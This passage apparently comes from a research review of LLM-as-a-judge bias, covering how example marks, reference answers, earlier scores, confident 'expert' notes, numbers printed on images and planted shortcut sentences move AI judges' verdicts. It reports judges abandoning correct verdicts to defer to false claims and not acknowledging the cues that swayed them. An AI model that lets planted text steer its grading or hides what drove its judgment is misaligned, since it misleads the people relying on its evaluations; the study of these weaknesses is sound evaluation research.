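The four sets without a Yes majority provide a better argument. They are the three in the table and an earlier set that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the analysis of verdicts. Acceptance on the NExT-QA test set varied by only 4.2 points across these sets, so replacing the example texts usually made little difference. The 27-point jump is far outside that range, and the Yes verdicts are its most plausible cause. But all four sets had the same mix of questions, so this comparison doesn't rule out the mix as a contributor. Testing several more sets with 75% Yes verdicts and the usual mix could rule it out.

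Ahmad and colleagues also report that the video model's answers to the 200 validation questions were byte-for-byte identical whatever the prompt contained. But elsewhere they write that examples with phrases as answers made the model's answers longer, which helped on NExT-QA and hurt on MSVD-QA. If examples do change the length of answers, it would be surprising for a sample of 200 to show no change.

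This is not a serious problem for the four-example results, because the acceptance rates on the validation answers and on the full test sets were similar, and both show the jump. It is a bigger problem for the one-example results, which come only from the full test sets, where the video model's answers may have changed along with the verdicts.

### A single Yes or No example

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the judge with one example instead of four. The individual results show that little evidence supports the differences mentioned earlier, of about 5 and 7 points, between Yes and No examples. The letters in the table stand for the five examples.

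| Example | Its verdict | Acceptance rate on NExT-QA | Acceptance rate on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1% | 77.7% |
| A | Yes | 58.4% | 78.7% |
| B | Yes | 63.6% | 78.1% |
| C | No | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| D | No | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| E | Left out of the comparison | 71.2% | 73.1% |

On NExT-QA, the acceptance rates for the Yes and No examples overlap, since acceptance was slightly higher after No example C than after Yes example A. On MSVD-QA, three of the four examples produced nearly the same rate, and example D accounts for almost all of the difference between the groups. Rates could also differ as much between two examples with the same verdict as between examples with opposite verdicts. The rates after the two No examples were 5.7 points apart on NExT-QA and 12 points apart on MSVD-QA.

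The conclusion for NExT-QA also depends on example E, which Ahmad and colleagues drew for a pilot before they began to control the verdicts. It produced the highest acceptance rate of any example. If its verdict was No, including it would raise the average for No examples to 61.0%, the same as the average for Yes examples. If its verdict was Yes, including it would increase the difference between the two averages to about 8.5 points.

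On MSVD-QA, the effect is the reverse of the one-sided pattern with four examples. Compared with the zero-shot judge, the two Yes examples raised acceptance by an average of 0.7 points, and the two No examples lowered it by 6.7. With so few examples this may be chance, but the result does not support the idea that a judge is hard to move toward No.

### How much the choice of example matters

Researchers who use one example in a prompt normally draw or write it once, then report the result as the effect of one-shot prompting. Ahmad and colleagues' results with five one-example prompts show how misleading this can be. With example E, the video model's accuracy on NExT-QA, as scored by the judge, was 16.1 points higher than without an example. Averaged over all five examples, the gain was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.126).

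Across the five draws, the judge's scores for the video model ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA (standard deviation 6.8 points) and from 65.0% to 78.7% on MSVD-QA (standard deviation 5.7). Each score is the percentage of answers the judge accepted, so a higher score may reflect a more lenient judge rather than better answers. On NExT-QA, the standard deviation was highest for questions about causes (10.0 points) and lowest for questions that asked for a description (3.4).

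Using four examples does not reliably solve the problem. With the 75% set included, the standard deviation on NExT-QA is nearly 12 points, larger than with one example. Without that set, the standard deviation is smaller than with one example, at 2.0 points on NExT-QA and 0.9 on MSVD-QA, but Ahmad and colleagues excluded the set only because they knew its verdicts were unbalanced. Someone who picked four examples without checking their verdicts could easily end up with such a set.

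We can't tell how much of the variation between single examples comes from their verdicts, because the examples also differed in their questions, their answers and possibly their effect on the video model.

### Reference answers with different scores

Numerical marks let an experimenter vary the score more finely. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt, while the judges scored responses from 1 to 5. Because the reference answered the same question as the response being judged, the results are only indirect evidence about examples.

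Li and colleagues used FLASK, a benchmark with 2,001 responses and human scores for each. FLASK supplies reference answers worth a 5. For lower scores, they had GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o write an answer that fitted the rubric's description of a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other model check it, repeating the process until the answer passed. They tested five judges: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

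References with scores of 1 to 4 strongly affected three of the judges, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models, which tended to give responses a score similar to the reference's. The same 2,001 responses appeared with each kind of reference, so their quality can't explain the change in scores.

DeepSeek-V3's scores moved toward those of lower-scored references, which is assimilation, but a reference marked 5 made it give fewer 5s. Without a reference, it gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. Ordinary responses may have looked worse next to an excellent answer, which is a contrast effect. That explanation is more likely than the judge merely copying the score or treating it as a sign that high scores were common, since either should have increased the number of 5s.

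The reference also affected how well the judges ranked the responses. Without one, Spearman's correlation with the human scores was between 0.50 and 0.55 for all five judges. In general, the correlation was higher when the reference had a higher score. Most references helped GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small, but the two Qwen judges improved only with references scored 4 or 5. The smaller Qwen model was also much less stable. Across the benchmarks, changing the reference moved its correlations by as much as 0.2, while the larger model's generally changed by no more than 0.03 under all the prompt changes that Li and colleagues tried.

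These results suggest that a reference answer is a useful standard when it is good and a distraction when it is poor. They don't isolate the effect of the score, because Li and colleagues wrote a separate answer for each one. A reference marked 2 was also a weak answer, so the text, the score or both may have affected the judgment.

The scores on the references were roughly fair, because a second model had checked each answer against the rubric. A judge that applied the scale correctly should have given a strong response a high score even next to a reference marked 2, so the shift toward low scores is better evidence of error than a shift caused by a deliberately wrong label. However, few people would choose a weak answer as a reference, and a judge may reasonably treat a "reference answer" as good. References that contain false statements raise a further problem, covered in a later section.

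### Scored essays as examples

Essay marking is closer to the teacher's prompts, because the example is a different piece of work with its own mark. In an early study of this kind, *Empirical Study of Large Language Models as Automated Essay Scoring Tools*, Xia, Mao and Zheng (2024) asked ChatGPT to mark essays from the official guide to the TOEFL, an English test, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some prompts contained a single example essay worth 1, 3 or 5 points.

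Agreement with the official marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each error by the square of its size, was 0.65 with only a basic description of the task and 0.78 with the scoring rules added. The best result, 0.83, came from the basic description with the 3-point example. This might suggest that an example from the middle of the scale is the best choice.

The evidence for this is very thin. The guide contains one essay for each mark, and the 3-point essay was the example, so only four essays remained. ChatGPT marked each of them three times. The 1-point essay received a 2 every time, and so did the 2-point essay. The 4-point essay received a 3 and two 4s, and the 5-point essay received three 4s. The squared errors add up to 7, compared with 41 expected by chance, which gives

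kappa = 1 − 7/41 = 0.829

If ChatGPT had given the best essay a 3 instead of a 4 in one of the three runs, kappa would have been 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The 3-point example would then have looked worse than the scoring rules.

The marks for the worst and best essays moved toward the middle, which might be assimilation to the example's score of 3. But Xia and colleagues report that ChatGPT generally had trouble giving the lowest and highest marks, so the shift may have happened even without the example. They also suspect that earlier prompts influenced later ones, and they describe some fluctuations as unexplained.

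In a follow-up, ChatGPT marked 32 high-scoring essays on 11 topics, using a prompt that contained the scoring rules and a 5-point example. It gave 27 of them a 4 or a 5. The test included no weak essays, so it can't show whether the example improved the marking or just made it more generous.

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) ran a much larger experiment on TOEFL essays. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old, marked 72 essays that experts had rated high, medium or low (24 each). The prompts contained up to three example essays, marked 4 if rated high, 3 if medium and 2 if low. Yoshida tested every possible sequence of ratings and drew the example essays three times for each sequence.

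Using only the prompts with three examples, Yoshida then ran a regression to estimate how the marks depended on the number of examples with each rating and on the rating of the last example. With the coefficients converted back into marks, replacing a low last example with a high one raised the marks of the three GPT-3.5 versions by about 0.3 points. The low and high examples' marks differed by 2 points, so the pull was between 0.14 and 0.17. For the three GPT-4 versions, it was between −0.02 and 0.03, which is practically zero.

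These estimates are for one example out of three, and the effect of a lone example could be larger or smaller. They also include the effect of the example's text. But the example marks all came from the same expert ratings, so at least part of the shift in GPT-3.5 was an error.

The examples may still have affected GPT-4's marks, even though their average pull was near zero. For each essay, Yoshida also calculated how much of the variation in its marks the examples' ratings could account for. The average was between 14% and 30% for the GPT-4 versions, similar to the 20% to 24% for GPT-3.5. The examples may have raised the marks of some essays and lowered those of others, leaving little average change. However, these percentages don't measure how large the variation was, and GPT-4's agreement with the experts varied less across prompts than GPT-3.5's did.

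The same pull could improve or worsen the marking, depending on the judge's initial tendency. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 marked too generously and the November 2023 version too harshly. A low-scoring last example raised agreement with the experts for the generous version and lowered it for the harsh one. Yoshida suggests that the example corrected the June version's generosity and added to the November version's harshness, but notes that this doesn't explain all the results.

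A pilot for this study came closest to changing only the score. Yoshida had GPT-3.5 mark 200 essays using three sets of scores for the high, medium and low examples: 4.5, 3 and 1.5; 4, 3 and 2; and 5, 3 and 1. GPT-3.5 agreed most with the experts when the scores were 4, 3 and 2, so the scores on the examples seem to have mattered. Yoshida used the pilot only to choose a scale and did not report how far the marks moved.

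### Leniency and copying in exam grading

Two studies of university exams and assignments did not vary the marks on the examples, but they help show what the examples do. One of them, *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), tested six models on work from a bioinformatics course. The models were too generous when the prompt contained only graded examples, stricter when it contained only a rubric, and in between when it contained both. The three prompts mostly did not differ significantly in how accurately the models applied the grading criteria. As with the judge of video answers, the prompt changed how generous the grading was much more than how well the models told good work from bad.

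*SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of university science exams, measured how often models copied an example's grade. When the prompt contained one graded answer to the same question and no reference answer, Mixtral and GPT-4V gave the example's grade 25% of the time, and Llama 3 did so 13% of the time. Mixtral and GPT-4V also graded worse with such an example than with one from a different question. The paper suggests that repeating the question's text in the prompt may have encouraged copying. More examples or a reference answer reduced the problem.

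Some of these matches must be coincidences, because an answer can deserve the same grade as the example. Without an example, Mixtral gave full points to 67.6% of answers, so it would often match a full-points example by chance. GPT-4V and Llama 3 gave full points to only 15.1% and 19.1% of answers. If all of Llama 3's matches were coincidences and GPT-4V matched by chance at the same rate, then GPT-4V copied the grade in about 14% of cases. A judge that copies this often and otherwise ignores the example has a pull of 0.14, so occasional copying alone could produce a shift about as large as the one in GPT-3.5's essay marks.

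## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score

Unlike the mark on an example, an earlier score is for the item the judge is grading, so the judge may reasonably use it. Suppose the teacher's model would give the student's answer a 7, and the prompt mentions that a colleague gave it a 3. If both graders are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is the average, 5, and the model is right to lower its score by two points. If the colleague chose the mark by rolling a die, the model should give it no weight, but it can't account for this unless the prompt includes that information.

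Social psychologists distinguish between treating other people's judgments as evidence and giving in to pressure to agree. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses this distinction to study language models, and notes that people also give advice too much or too little weight. A shift toward an earlier score can therefore be reasonable. To show that it is a fault, an experimenter needs a score known to be wrong or uninformative, and some idea of how much a careful judge would have trusted it.

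### Random low scores on fixed answers

Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a system that sends rejected work back for revision. An answer passes if it scores at least 4.0 out of 5. Otherwise, the writer revises it and the judge scores the new version, and the old score may still be in the prompt. The experiment used 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer to each. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers under instructions to make them competent but not exceptional.

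Eight models judged these answers under three conditions:

- no information about earlier attempts;
- a notice that the answer was a revision;
- the same notice with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random earlier score, always below the pass mark.

Each model judged each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), which produced 185,271 valid scores. Because these scores all concern the same 20 answers, Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling the tasks instead of the individual scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

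| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
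| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

The average fell for all eight models, and the interval excludes zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. But for Llama-3.3-70B, the drop is too small to matter. Claude's wide interval means its reaction varied a lot from task to task. Across models, the average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews. Temperature made little difference.

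Gemma's scores fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek's, but its acceptance rate fell more, presumably because more of its scores were just above 4.0.

Some answers scored close to 5 without any metadata, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise, but this can't explain the whole effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and task where the average without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

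### A pull toward the number or a general loss of trust

The scores may have dropped because the judge moved them toward the earlier score in its prompt, or because it became stricter with any answer that had failed before, whatever the earlier score. The attempt number and the new prompt layout may also have affected the scores, since they appeared only in the third condition.

Some strictness might be reasonable, because the earlier score belonged to a previous version of the answer, and a writer whose draft was very poor may be less likely to produce an excellent revision. The scores carried no such information here, but only because the experimenters drew them at random.

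High earlier scores would have helped to separate these reactions, because a judge that moves toward the number should give higher scores after seeing a 5. A prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number would also have helped. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses this kind of control for estimation questions.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the size of the earlier score mattered, using GPT-4.1 and one creative-writing task. The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with an earlier score. They also recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the digits of its score. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. With an earlier score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100%, and changing the earlier score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made almost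 no difference.

This looks more like a general loss of trust than a pull toward the number. However, the probabilities appear to cover only the first digit of the score. The mean of 4.36 implies that many scores had decimals, so the probabilities would miss a shift from 4.2 after a low number to 4.5 after a higher one. In the same test on three Llama models, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, and it was much weaker. The other two hardly reacted to the metadata.

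A second test of GPT-4.1, on a summary about relativity, gave a different result. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.267 points. If this relationship is linear, the mean new score was about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a 3.9. The mean without metadata was 4.245, so an earlier score of 3.9, just below the pass mark, hardly lowered the new score. This pattern fits a pull toward the earlier score, with little sign of a general loss of trust. The same model may therefore react in either way, depending on the task.

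### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the relativity summary to test two possible remedies. In one prompt, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Mean without metadata | Mean with an earlier score | Change | Change per point of earlier score |
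|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the judge more sensitive to the number and increased the overall drop. This may be because a longer analysis gives the model more opportunities to bring in the earlier score, but the experiment did not test this explanation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that additional reasoning did not reduce anchoring on general estimation questions.

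With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the judge's marks still fell by almost half a point. An experimenter who compared only high and low earlier scores would have found an effect of about zero and concluded that the warning had worked. These results come from one model and one summary, and could easily differ on other tasks.

### Wrong labels on compliance messages

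Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

The first part of the test used the classifier's 222 errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message. The rate was no lower, at 23.0%, when the prompt also called the case a revision, but it fell to 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label.

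For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the experimenters picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it gave 17 the wrong label shown in the prompt.

These messages provide better evidence than the scores do of a pull toward the earlier verdict, because a wrong answer could either match that verdict or differ from it. If the metadata had only made GPT-4.1 less careful, both kinds of error should have become more common. Instead, answers that matched the wrong label in the prompt rose from 25 to 41, while other wrong answers rose only from 27 to 28.

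The experiment showed the judge only wrong labels, so it can't measure how much correct ones would help, and it doesn't establish that a real system should hide the classifier's labels. Without labels, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, while the classifier got 219 right. The labels were therefore about as reliable as the judge's own verdicts, and a sensible judge would have given them considerable weight. In a real system, the judge would also have seen the 219 correct labels, which might have helped with the 52 of those messages that GPT-4.1 got wrong on its own.

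The two remedies had different effects here than on the summary.

| Prompt | Classifier errors corrected without a label | Corrected with the wrong label | Correct verdicts that flipped to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7 of 163 |

With the warning, the wrong labels no longer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages, which was 74.4% with or without them. The labels still kept the judge from correcting some of the classifier's errors. Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge correct more of those errors, but much of this gain disappeared when the prompt included the wrong label. The reasoning also lowered accuracy on the other messages to 68.0%, even without a label.

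A warning may work better on labels than on scores because a judge can set aside a specific label and choose between the other two, while a vague impression that an answer is weak can affect any score. This is a guess, since the two tests also differed in material and number of items.

### Earlier verdicts in both directions

Other experiments have used high earlier scores as well as low ones. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, asked six small vision-language models to rate the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10. Each photograph had a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" printed on it, with the number varying from 0 to 10. Ratings moved in both directions. Compared with its ratings of the same photographs without text, MiniCPM-V-4's ratings were 1.93 points lower when the printed number was 0 and 1.04 points higher when it was 8. The most affected model,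 Qwen3-VL-8B, gave exactly the printed rating whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

The models may have treated this text as an instruction. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models, including "Another person rated this 8/10", which is much more like an earlier score. That wording generally had the weakest effect of the four, but it still changed the ratings. High numbers raised the ratings, which a general loss of trust can't explain.

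Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested more capable judges. These judges evaluated the work of AI agents on tasks such as moving data between databases or fixing software. They could check the facts themselves by inspecting the files, querying the databases and running the code. Each judge first reached a verdict on its own. It then judged the same work again, with a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

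The note flipped 78 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 731 correct verdicts (11%) and 287 of Claude Opus 4.7's 747 (38%). In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the new database as required, but still gave the work a failing verdict and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues used other language models to classify the flips, and attributed 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's to this kind of deference, in which the judge first reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

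False reports of failure misled the judges more than false reports of success did. On four of the five sets of tasks combined, every judge failed good work at more than twice the rate it passed bad work. For Opus, the rates were 55% and 24%. The fifth set, software fixes, showed the opposite pattern. If judges that score answers are also easier to move downward, high earlier scores would have raised marks by less than the drop Kapetanovic and colleagues measured.

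Brown and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the kinds of error in failed work, and varied the wording of the note. Sonnet added 80% of the error types it had previously left off its list when the note said a domain expert's review had found the errors, and 38% when the note said another language model had found them. Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" reduced the effect from 62% to 22%. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of the same length.

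These controls show that the judge reacted to the claim itself, not just to the extra text. They also suggest that it treated the claim as evidence, since it gave more weight to confident statements and better sources. But it often gave the claim more weight than its own direct checks.

Treating the note as evidence sometimes helped. Since the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. After reading it, Sonnet corrected 81 wrong verdicts and reversed 78 correct ones. Opus corrected 150 and reversed 287 correct ones. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet's rate of harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but also cut its rate of helpful flips from 30% to 12%.

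The models in these experiments range from 2024 releases to Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, and newer judges are not clearly harder to influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, including some that mentioned majority opinions or invoked authority. On average, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

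### Score guidance in peer review

An earlier score can also change the reasons that a judge gives. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models review 98 health research papers and score each from 1 to 4. Specialists at a British university had already reviewed and scored these papers. Some prompts included a score, supposedly from a specialised screening model, with instructions to treat it as a "Bayesian prior" and depart from it only if the paper provided substantial evidence. A model that moved toward the score was therefore following instructions.

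In one test, every paper appeared with each of the four possible scores. In the main setting, which used Llama-3.1-8B, the final score matched the supplied one in 31.9% of cases. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, because exactly one of the four would equal its own. If Llama otherwise ignored the number, it copied it in only about 9% of cases:

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.25 ≈ 0.32

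Across the seven combinations of model and prompt layout, the match rate ranged from 31.9% to 48.4%. By the same calculation, the highest rate corresponds to copying in about 31% of cases.

In another test, the prompt gave the model the specialists' own score. Agreement with the specialists rose in all seven combinations, most clearly for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, where it went from 63.9% to 84.4%. The prompt contained the right answer, so this improvement doesn't mean the model had become a better reviewer.

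For the smaller Llama in the main setting, agreement rose only from 49.0% to 55.1%. The model corrected 69 scores but also changed 51 that had been right, even though the correct score was in the prompt. Many of these changes were probably random, because without guidance the same model's agreement with the specialists varied from 42% to 58% depending on the sampling settings. The larger Llama corrected 76 scores and changed only 16 that had been right, which is much better evidence that the guidance had an effect.

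Preiss and Yang then compared the text of the smaller Llama's reviews with and without guidance. They used a classifier to label sentences as describing strengths or weaknesses, and subtracted the share of weaknesses from the share of strengths. This difference typically rose by 12.5 percentage points when guidance corrected a score that had been too low, but by only 2.2 points when the score stayed too low. The share of sentences about novel or world-leading work typically fell by 6.4 points when guidance corrected a score that had been too high, but rose by 4.3 points when the score stayed too high.

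The written reasons changed along with the scores. Since the prompt asked for the detailed reports before the overall score, the supplied number may have influenced the reasons first and, through them, the score. But random variation could also produce some of this pattern, because a review that happens to be more positive will tend to end with a higher score. Most of the other combinations of model and prompt showed the same pattern, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

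When a score was corrected, the review usually did not include the specialists' reasons. In cases where the unguided score had been too high, the reviews covered only about 24% of the specialists' criticisms when the score was corrected, and 20% when it stayed too high. A reader may not be able to tell from such a review where the score came from. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that judges failed to acknowledge the cues that had moved their verdicts.

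### Stated error counts and the illusion of accuracy

The error-counting experiment by Yang (not the Yang who co-wrote the peer-review study) shows how a number in the prompt can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Yang used 123 passages, each with three to seven errors, from essays by learners of English. Some prompts overstated or understated the number of errors, one stated the correct number, and one gave no number.

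Yang measured agreement on the count with a score that reaches 1 when the reported and true numbers are equal:

count score = 2 × (smaller number) / (reported number + true number)

This score does not depend on which errors the model found. If a passage has four errors and the model lists four imaginary ones, the count score is still 1.

When the prompt didn't give the number of errors, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many on average, and its count score was 0.58. When the prompt gave the correct number, the count score rose to 0.99, but a separate measure of how well the listed errors matched the real ones stayed at 0.20. The model had adjusted the length of its list without getting better at finding errors.

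To check this result, Yang had the models rewrite 83 of the passages, then used software to compare their corrections with those of human annotators. On average across the six models, stating the correct number raised the count score by 0.22 but raised the match with human corrections by only 0.04.

A low number can also make a judge leave out errors that it would otherwise report. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in one passage when the prompt gave no number, but only two when the prompt said there were two. The human annotator had marked four.

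The two Gemini models' answers barely changed with the numbers in the prompt, but the models may not have been less susceptible to anchoring. They reported two to three errors too few on average regardless of the prompt, so a strong tendency to report few errors could have hidden any effect of the numbers.

Stating the number of errors did seem to help one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the number did not have to be correct. In the original 123 passages, the match between listed and real errors rose from 0.28 with no number to 0.51 with the correct number, 0.46 with a number two too high, and 0.56 with a number two too low. Without a number, the model had reported almost three errors too many per passage, so the correct number may have helped it drop the doubtful ones.

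## Experiments that change what the example says

The teacher's example marked 9 may be correct, but it may also be long, neatly laid out and full of equations. A judge could learn from it what good physics looks like, or only that long answers get high marks. Both lessons would lead to similar marks for most students' work, because better answers tend to be longer and tidier. To tell the lessons apart, an experimenter needs answers that would get different marks under each, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

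### Crossing a surface feature with quality

Suppose the teacher has two equally good example answers, both marked 9, but one is long and the other is short. The judge marks the same two students' answers twice, once after each example.

| Example in the prompt | Long wrong answer | Short correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer marked 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Short answer marked 9 | 4.2 | 7.4 | −3.2 |

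The difference changes by 1.2 points, which measures how much more the judge rewards length after the long example. A judge that learned only the standard would show no change, because the two examples are equally good. Other effects cancel out, since a judge made more generous by a 9 in the prompt would raise both marks together, and a judge that already prefers long answers would do so after either example. In this hypothetical case, the judge always ranks the correct answer first, so checking only its ranking would not reveal the effect of the example's length.

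Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, formalised a similar design for classification tasks. In their examples, two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The test texts were positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, on which the two features disagree. For each feature h, they measured how often the model's prediction f(x) matched it:

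h-accuracy = (number of test texts where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test texts)

The accuracies for the two features add up to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that the model has no preference.

A prompt with a single example is always ambiguous in this way. The example answer has a certain length, layout, topic and quality, and its mark doesn't show which of these mattered. The judge can only use the rubric and its training to work that out.

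### Shortcuts in classification tasks

Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples and no instructions. When the labels could stand for either sentiment or a shallower feature, such as a review's length or final punctuation mark, both models' answers mostly followed sentiment. On tasks with a pair of texts, such as answering a question about a passage, the original GPT-3's answers tended to follow the shallow feature, while those of the version trained to follow instructions followed the meaningful one.

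Instructions could also change which feature the model used. Averaged across tasks, the instruction-trained model followed the alternative feature on 30.5% of test texts. An instruction that named this feature raised the figure by 24.2 percentage points, and adding an explanation to each example raised it by 33.8. A judge's prompt usually contains a rubric that names the relevant qualities, so shortcuts may be less likely than with examples alone.

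Other experiments planted a shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled examples. They added a meaningless sentence, "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label and to test texts whose correct label was the other one. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of the largest OPT model fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. Adding the sentence only to the examples, or only to the test texts, had a much smaller effect, so the models had learned to connect the sentence with the label. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, could also serve as the shortcut.

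In one of these tests, Tang and colleagues used eight examples and added the sentence to just one of them. This lowered accuracy more than adding it to half of them did. They concluded that models can pick up a shortcut from a single occurrence. This may be similarity matching, since only one example ends with the same odd sentence as the test text. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect" of this kind in classification tasks, which occurs whether or not the matching example's label is right.

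Tang and colleagues also reported that larger models relied more on shortcuts, but their results support this only in part. The smallest GPT-2 model already performed at chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the four OPT models, the largest lost about twice as much accuracy as the smallest when the shortcut was a single word (20.2 versus 9.9 points on average across three sets of reviews). When the shortcut was a sentence, the losses were similar, at 33.2 and 29.7 points.

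Models can also copy an answer without any such resemblance. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the examples. For instance, after a prompt shows that "New York" has two vowels and "Lyon" has one, the model may answer that "Florida" has two instead of three. In three small models, most errors on simple word tasks were copying errors. Ali and colleagues used the vowel task to find neurons that contributed to copying, and switching them off improved performance on many other tasks. This suggests that copying is partly separate from learning the task.

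The same definition would make the grade-copying rates in *SciEx* more informative, because it leaves out matches where the example's grade was right.

### False solutions to physics questions

A judge can also take a final answer from its prompt without understanding the work. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with model solutions, which are reference answers, not examples in the strict sense. GPT-3.5 answered 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark served as the standard.

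Five models marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The experimenters had DeepSeek-V3.2 create each false solution by making one change to the correct one, such as flipping a sign, introducing a factor of ten or doubling the main value. The table gives the mean absolute error as a fraction of the available marks, followed by Spearman's correlation with the human marks. The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

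| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: correct solution | Error: false solution | Correlation: no solution | Correlation: correct solution | Correlation: false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
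| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The correct solution made every model more accurate, and the false one made every model much less accurate than having no solution. Most of the added error came from good answers. With a false solution, the 652 answers that deserved full marks lost on average between about 29% and 60% of their marks, depending on the model. The models clearly relied on the false solution, but not completely, since they still gave these answers a good part of the marks.

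With false solutions, the committee's rank correlation fell only from 0.849 to 0.772, but the individual models' correlations fell by between 0.10 and 0.20. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that false solutions leave the ranking intact, which understates the effect on individual models. Averaging hides part of that effect, because if two of the five models reject a correct answer, its average mark is still higher than that of an answer that all five reject.

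A moderate rank correlation also doesn't show that a judge has assessed the physics independently. Suppose six of ten one-mark answers are correct, and a judge given a false solution rejects three of the correct answers and all four wrong ones. Its mean error is 0.3, but no wrong answer ranks above a correct one, and Spearman's correlation is still 0.53. The judge still gets the ranking partly right because wrong answers rarely match the false solution either. To test the judge more thoroughly, an experimenter would also need wrong answers that match it.

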